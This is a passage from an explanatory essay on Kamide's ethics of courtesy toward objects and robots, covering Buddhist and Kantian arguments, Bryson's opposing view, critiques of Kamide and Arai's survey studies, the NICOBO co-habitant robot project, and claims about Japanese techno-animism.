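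Kamide could add a duty of good design without giving up *muki*. Designing a robot is a way of using technology, since the designer applies motors, cameras and software to some purpose. But *muki* would then describe the motors and software better than it describes the finished robot, which already reflects the designer's choices.

### Neutral things with Buddha-nature

A robot can be neither good nor bad and still have Buddha-nature, because Buddha-nature doesn't depend on good behaviour. In Mori's story, the robot shows its Buddha-nature completely because it has no cravings, and a thing without cravings is neither kind nor cruel. The two ideas are compatible to this extent.

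A landmine has no cravings either, so it would show its Buddha-nature as fully as a teacup does. Respecting the landmine presumably means defusing it carefully, since it can't mean letting it do what its makers built it for. Moro draws on the philosopher Masahiro Morioka to make a related complaint about Mori, that people who look for harmony in nature and life tend to forget that both are also sources of evil.

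The idea of dignity is harder to reconcile with *muki*. If an object has dignity regardless of who uses it, then at least one value doesn't come from its users, yet Kamide told Weng that the technology of robotics has no values. The best way to resolve this conflict is probably to read "good" and "bad" in the interview as "useful" and "harmful", since Kamide explains there that useful technology is positive and that it would be bad if technology harmed people. The doctrine would then be about usefulness and harm, and an object could still have another kind of worth. However, Kamide doesn't draw this distinction in the interview.

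### Kicking a robot that feels nothing

A man comes home angry and kicks a household robot he owns. The robot feels nothing, the kick does no damage, and nobody sees it. Has he done anything wrong?

On the indirect-duty view, people should treat robots decently for the sake of humans. The view is modeled on Immanuel Kant's argument that people owe animals nothing directly, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard in dealing with humans too. The robot ethicist Kate Darling applies this argument to social robots, which people tend to treat as if they were alive. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, point out that people see social meaning even in the movements of geometric shapes, and that designers of social robots deliberately use this tendency. If the man gets used to kicking something that seems alive, he may find it easier to kick a dog or a child.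 Darling suggests that the law could protect social robots somewhat as it protects animals.

Kamide can agree that the problem is in the man and not in the robot. But Darling's argument works best for robots that seem alive, while manners toward things apply just as much if he kicks a chair. Darling's argument also depends on the kick's effects. If kicking robots turned out to make people calmer and gentler with their families, the objection would disappear. Kamide thinks the kick shows a disordered mind whatever its effects.

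Kamide's view is closer to another passage in Kant, from *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Kant objects there even to the wanton destruction of crystals and plants, because it weakens our disposition to love things apart from their use, and he treats this as a failure in a duty to oneself. Kamide writes about learning and Kant about duty, but for both, a person can go wrong in how they treat a lifeless thing before anyone else is hurt.

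The law can protect robots without giving them rights. Nagashima (2021), in *ロボットの保護・利用に関する法・倫理・政策* (roughly, "Law, ethics and policy on the protection and use of robots"), compares conversational robots with animals under Japan's animal-protection law, on the premise that the subjects of law are human. Nagashima proposes different legal treatment for robots in development, in trials and in everyday use. This would allow the engineer to kick a walking robot to test its balance. Kamide's idea of manners could allow it too, because the engineer, unlike the angry man, is paying close attention to how the robot responds.

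Yamaguchi (2022) starts from advice close to Kamide's but moves from respect to rights, which Kamide's essay and interview do not. In a talk, Yamaguchi recommended using things with respect, returning them to nature with gratitude and remembering their benefits. Yamaguchi also holds that all the living and non-living things that humans love have certain rights in human society, and that robots can demand a right from humans. On this view, whether the man has violated the robot's rights would depend on whether anybody loves it.

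The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes nearly the opposite position. In her 2010 chapter "Robots should be slaves", she argues that robots are tools that people own, and that we shouldn't build robots to which we would owe anything. She thinks people who treat robots as persons give them time and care that humans need, and make it easier for owners and makers to escape responsibility. On this view, the man who kicks the robot has wronged nobody, and if the robot whimpers, we should ask why its designers made it do that.

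Like Bryson, Kamide doubts that robots are a special kind of machine and holds people responsible for what robots do. But Kamide thinks people should have manners toward tools too, so "it's only a tool" doesn't excuse the kick. Bryson needn't object to that, any more than to a carpenter who looks after their chisels. The two disagree about whether a robot might be a friend. Kamide worries that people will rule this out by how they frame the question, while Bryson thinks it is a mistake to encourage people to see robots as friends.

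Bryson's point about time and care is a serious objection for Kamide, because an hour someone spends being considerate to a robot can't also be spent with their grandmother. Kamide's best answer would be that people who treat things with care also treat each other with more care, which psychologists can test.

If the robot could feel the kick, most people would think kicking it was much worse, and Buddhism offers some support for this view. Moro describes an older Buddhist tradition, Abhidharma, in which consciousness is the mark of a living being, and argues that harming any sentient being, human or not, is unwholesome. Moro doesn't rule out that a computer could acquire a stream of consciousness. Kamide's manners apply to a paper screen as well as to a robot, so they don't explain why the robot's pain would make such a difference.

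## What studies show about care for robots and Japanese culture

Kamide's claim that good manners toward things help to put the mind in order is partly psychological, and Kamide has collected data that bear on it. The idea for the research came from Mori's robot contest. Kamide and Arai (2021) report in *Caring for Things Helps Humans Grow* that students wrote after the contest that they could no longer handle things roughly and had also become more considerate of other people. Such testimonials are weak evidence, because students usually know what the organisers hope to read.

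### Caring for pens and computers

Kamide and Arai asked 64 people what they paid attention to when they handled things courteously. Of these, 41 practised calligraphy, tea ceremony, flower arrangement, judo or kendo, and 23 were ordinary workers. The researchers turned the 196 answers into 16 questionnaire items, and 687 other workers rated the tool they used most in their jobs on these items. Based on the ratings, the items fell into two groups: "Care", which covers how people handle the object, such as not being rough with it, and "Learning", which covers what they think they gain from it, such as self-control.

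In the first round, most comments about seeing oneself or other people differently came from the practitioners, and very few from the workers. Tea teachers often tell pupils that handling a bowl properly builds character, so a pupil who reports this may have noticed a real change or may be repeating the lesson. The learning items can't distinguish between these possibilities because they only record whether people believe they have learned something, and nobody asked their families whether they had changed.

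In a second study, 195 workers showed how connected they felt to a tool by choosing one of eight pictures of two circles, ranging from completely separate to heavily overlapping. The more careful half averaged 4.92 on this eight-point scale and the less careful half 4.24. The difference, about a third of a standard deviation, was barely statistically significant. Care accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in how connected people felt. People who scored high on learning but low on care felt the least connected, averaging 4.08.

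The researchers adjusted these results for how long people had used the object, but the reported durations look unreliable. The average was over 14 years, although the most common choice was a personal computer. The longest was 841 months, just over 70 years, but nobody in the sample was older than 69. Some people may have reported how long they had used computers in general.

The third study asked 600 people about caring for things and learning from them, 42 kinds of environmentally friendly behaviour, and their satisfaction with life. In the researchers' statistical model, people who learned more from things behaved in more environmentally friendly ways, and those who did so were more satisfied with their lives. Care had no significant direct link to environmental behaviour. Kamide and Arai suggest that handling things carefully isn't enough, and that people may start thinking about the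 wider world only after learning something from the things they handle.

Kamide and Arai (2024), in *Human–object interaction, connectedness with nature, and life satisfaction*, returned to the question with 1,102 Japanese adults. Each chose one thing they owned and used daily. The most common choices were computers and other digital devices (458 people) and clothing or accessories (248). They then answered four items on care, four on learning, and questions about their connection with nature, their satisfaction with life and five environmental habits, such as sorting rubbish and taking reusable bags to the shop. These were the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

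| | Connection with nature | Environmental habits | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.29 | 0.37 | −0.004 |
| Learning | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

People who took more care of their things were no more satisfied with their lives than other people. Those who felt they learned from their things were slightly more satisfied, but the correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in life satisfaction.

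The environmental results are also hard to reconcile with those from 2021. In 2021, learning predicted environmental behaviour and care dropped out of the model. In 2024, care correlated about three times as strongly with environmental habits as learning did. The two surveys measured environmental behaviour differently, and people in the earlier one rated their treatment of objects in general instead of one object, which may explain the conflict. But the idea that people have to learn from things before they care about nature needs stronger evidence than these surveys provide.

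### What the correlations can't show

The data in the 2021 paper can't show that caring for things helped anybody, although its title contains the word "helps". Everyone in the third study answered all the questions in a single survey. Kamide and Arai chose the direction of the arrows in the model, and a model can fit the data well even when some arrows point the wrong way. People who are already content might simply be more patient with their belongings.

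Personality could also explain much of the pattern. In 2021, care for one particular object correlated at 0.73 with care for objects in general, which suggests that some people are just careful. A conscientious person puts the scissors back in the drawer and sorts the rubbish, without either habit causing the other. Kamide and Arai raise a similar possibility about wealth, since richer people may get more environmental education. They also say that their survey doesn't establish causes.

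Life satisfaction is an odd way to test Kamide's view. On the questionnaire, people say whether their life is close to their ideal and whether they would change anything if they could live it again. Someone with a well-ordered mind could answer no to the first question because they are poor or ill. So the near-zero correlation with care doesn't refute the claim that manners put the mind in order, and the small positive correlations with learning do little to confirm it.

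How people treat each other would be a better outcome to measure, since Kamide's best reply to Bryson depends on it. One of the learning items records people's own opinion of whether they learn from the object to be kind to those around them, but neither paper measures how they behave toward anyone.

An experiment would be much better evidence than another survey. Researchers could ask a random half of an office's staff to spend five minutes a day cleaning their tools and putting them away properly. After two months, they could ask colleagues who didn't know about the request whether each person had become more considerate. If the two groups didn't differ, Kamide could still say that two months is too short, since people practise tea ceremony for decades.

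### Living with NICOBO

In *Caring for Things Helps Humans Grow*, Kamide and Arai note that it may take effort to be courteous to objects that show neither resistance nor admiration. A robot that reacts to its owner, unlike a pen or a coat, removes some of this effort. That might make good manners easier to learn, or it might mean that people are only responding to the robot's charm and would go back to treating ordinary objects carelessly.

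Kamide is now studying people who live with a robot, as part of a project on "co-habitant robots", which are designed to form close relationships with the people they live with rather than do chores. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's page *Transdisciplinary Study on the ELSI of Building Intimate Relationship*, the project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and brings together law, robotics, psychology and anthropology. It aims to propose laws and an ethical code for engineers. Kamide leads the psychology group under Inatani.

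The robot is Panasonic's NICOBO. It suits a project concerned with "weak robots", a design approach developed by the roboticist Michio Okada. Designers leave a weak robot incomplete rather than trying to make it perform its tasks perfectly, and they expect people to grow closer to it as they deal with its shortcomings.

Inatani, in *「共棲ロボット」との親密な関係形成におけるELSIに関する越境型文理融合研究*, the project's report for 2024–25, describes a survey of 336 NICOBO owners that began in October 2024. Of these, 240 were women, and the average age was 50. The survey covered six things:

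- how carefully they treated NICOBO;
- what they learned from interacting with it;
- how far they felt at one with it;
- signs of dependence, such as thinking about it all day or neglecting other important activities;
- loneliness;
- satisfaction with life.

The questions about dependence are a good addition because they address a claim the earlier surveys could not check. Kamide and Arai argued in 2021 that feeling connected to an object through careful use differs from depending on it, because people who depend on a thing lose control of themselves. With the NICOBO data, the team can see whether the owners who feel most at one with the robot also neglect other things for it. The team also expected the links between owners and robots to be stronger among lonelier people.

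The report gives the survey's design but none of its results. NICOBO does not appear in any title on the list of Kamide's publications that Kyoto University updated in October 2026.

The survey results will describe a selected group. Panasonic emailed customers who had a service contract for the robot, so people who had given up on NICOBO and cancelled were unlikely to hear about the survey, and people who loved it had the most reason to answer. Pilot interviews with nine users by the project's anthropologist, Hirofumi Katsuno, have the same problem. Inatani acknowledges that all of the interviewees were keen to build a relationship with the robot, and that none had quickly stopped using it or reacted badly to it. If such owners turn out to be happy, that would tell us little about what would happen if a care home gave every resident a NICOBO.

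### A thing, a person or something else

The project's experiment avoids part of this problem by giving about 80 NICOBOs to people who have never interacted with a robot. The participants are still volunteers, but they haven't already chosen and paid for a NICOBO. Forty get one with the features that the researchers think bring about co-habitation, and forty get one without them. Inatani doesn't specify the features. The team planned a year-long experiment, but paperwork delays with Panasonic cut it to six months. By the time of the report, 65 people had completed the initial tests and 27 had answered the two-month questionnaire.

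The researchers want to know whether people who live with the robot keep seeing it as a mere thing, or come to see it as more like a person or as a third kind of being that is neither human nor robot. People asked directly might only say what they think they ought to, so the team also scans their brains before and after the six months. Representational similarity analysis compares the patterns of brain activity that different things produce. If a participant's response to NICOBO became more like their response to people, that would suggest that their brain now groups the two more closely. A second test measures how much one item speeds up people's reactions to another.

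This bears directly on the boundary between robots and humans that Kamide discusses in the 2015 essay. If the boundary is partly a habit, people should be able to lose some of it, and living with a robot for six months is a reasonable test. We couldn't tell from the result whether NICOBO is a person, because a brain can also respond to a doll's face.

Everyone in the study lives with a NICOBO, so comparing the two conditions can only test the added features, not the effect of having a robot. If both groups become less lonely, the cause may be the robots or the researchers' attention. With only 40 people in each group, a single comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 of a standard deviation, nearly twice the gap in felt connection between careful and less careful workers in 2021. People who get bored with the robot are also more likely to drop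 out, which would make the remaining participants look more attached.

The "third kind of being" would be particularly hard to establish. Brain activity that differs from the patterns for both people and objects might just be the pattern for pets, since most people already have a category for nonhuman companions in the home. The researchers would need to compare NICOBO with a dog or a cat before claiming to have found anything new.

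### Is this a Japanese attitude?

All the data so far come from Japan. Many people believe the Japanese have a special affinity with robots, and if that is true, Kamide's findings might not apply elsewhere.

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gave a popular version of this belief in a 2018 essay for *Wired*, "Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not". According to Ito, Japanese people can accept robots as fellow inhabitants of the world because in Shinto everything has a spirit. In Jewish and Christian traditions, he writes, humans are above the rest of nature, which makes it easier to see robots as servants who may one day revolt. Scholars call this kind of explanation techno-animism.

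In 2024, Kamide and Arai wrote that the Japanese strongly believe in respecting the dignity of objects and acknowledging the life in them, while Western culture tends to see humans as rational beings who control objects and nature. They gave this as a reason for caution about applying their results elsewhere. But they rely on other writers for this claim, and they didn't ask any of their 1,102 respondents whether objects have life or dignity.

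In 2021 they offered a different explanation, that Japanese people tend to see themselves as interdependent with others and to notice the context around an object. This doesn't require any belief about spirits. If it's right, people in other interdependent societies should treat things with similar care, even where few people are animists. If the religious explanation is right, believers in Japan should take more care of things than non-believers there. Both predictions would be fairly easy to test.

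Kamide has compared Japan with other countries. Kyoto University lists a 2017 paper with Arai on how comfortable people in the US and Japan find humanlike robots, a 2019 paper that adds China, and a 2025 paper on how people in Dubai and Japan evaluate a robotic avatar. The list gives only the papers' titles, not their results. The 2019 title uses the Japanese word *anshin*, which means peace of mind or a feeling of safety.

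Feeling safe with a robot (*anshin*) is different from respecting it or seeing a soul in it. People feel safe with their fridges without doing either. Japanese folklore includes old tools that come to life and take revenge on the owners who threw them out, and someone who took these stories seriously might be very careful with a robot without feeling at all comfortable around it. So even a large difference in *anshin* between Japan and the US would be poor evidence for techno-animism. The countries also differ in how many robots people have encountered and what films they have seen, which could explain the difference instead.

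It isn't clear that the Japanese like robots more than people elsewhere do. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes toward robots in seven countries in 2007 and found that the Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, while the Americans were the least negative.

### Beliefs or habits

The philosopher Makoto Kureha argued in a 2021 critique that the evidence doesn't support techno-animism as an account of how the Japanese relate to robots. The account also treats Japanese religion as more uniform than it is. Not every Japanese person inherits Mori's modern reading of Buddha-nature, for example.

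The anthropologist Fabio Gygi, who has studied Japanese memorial rites for dolls and robots, focuses more on what people do to make an object seem alive than on what they believe about its soul. This approach better explains the Buddhist funerals, with incense and a chanting priest, that owners have held for Sony's AIBO robot dogs. A mourner can attend one without believing the robot had a soul, just as someone can touch wood without believing in wood spirits. Americans have mourned robots too. When the household robot Jibo said goodbye to its owners with a last dance in 2019, American media reported it as a lonely death.

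Some of the practices are also quite new, and companies have helped to create them. Tech Briefs' *People Not Design Features Make a Robot Social* describes fieldwork by the researcher Kamino, who visited Japanese homes, robot shops, cafés and conventions. Manufacturers gave their robots familiar designs and sponsored events where owners could meet. Owners then began to meet regularly in public with their robots and to include them in everyday life with friends. One couple had chosen a robot over a living pet because it carried less "emotional risk", and had planned who would look after it when they died. They wanted company and had met other people who treated robots the same way, which is enough to explain their behavior without an ancient belief about spirits.

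Katsuno's work for the co-habitant robot project suggests something similar. According to Inatani's summary, Katsuno expects the Japanese interest in weak robots to have several sources, including growing loneliness, manga, games in which players raise a creature, and a philosophical preference for thinking in terms of relationships. These are all part of Japanese culture, but companies can export manga and games, and many people outside Japan are also lonely.

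### Does Kamide need the cultural claim?

Kamide's ethical argument doesn't depend on the Japanese being special. Someone in Ohio who mends a chair could learn as much as the owner of the torn screen. Kant, who had no animist heritage to draw on, came to a similar view about lifeless things. Violinists and carpenters in many countries look after their instruments and tools, and some would say this has taught them patience.

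Relying on the cultural claim would weaken the argument. If most Japanese people believed that robots have a kind of life, that would explain why they treated robots well, but it wouldn't show that the belief was true or that anyone else should share it. An argument based on a nation's beliefs also gives people in that nation who don't share them little reason to accept it.

Culture may still affect how easily people can take up Kamide's advice. In Japan, a beginner can take a class to learn the set procedures for handling a tea bowl or a calligraphy brush. People without such a tradition have to work out for themselves how to show good manners toward a robot, and may feel silly doing it.

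It is not known whether the benefits are the same elsewhere, and surveys in Japan can't show this. Kamide's current grant on cultural diversity lists "acceptance" and "cultural comparison" among its keywords, but comparing acceptance would be less useful than asking people in several countries the same questions about care and learning, along with whether they think objects have spirits. If careful people learned as much from their things whatever they believed about spirits, Kamide could drop the contrast between Japan and the West without weakening the argument.
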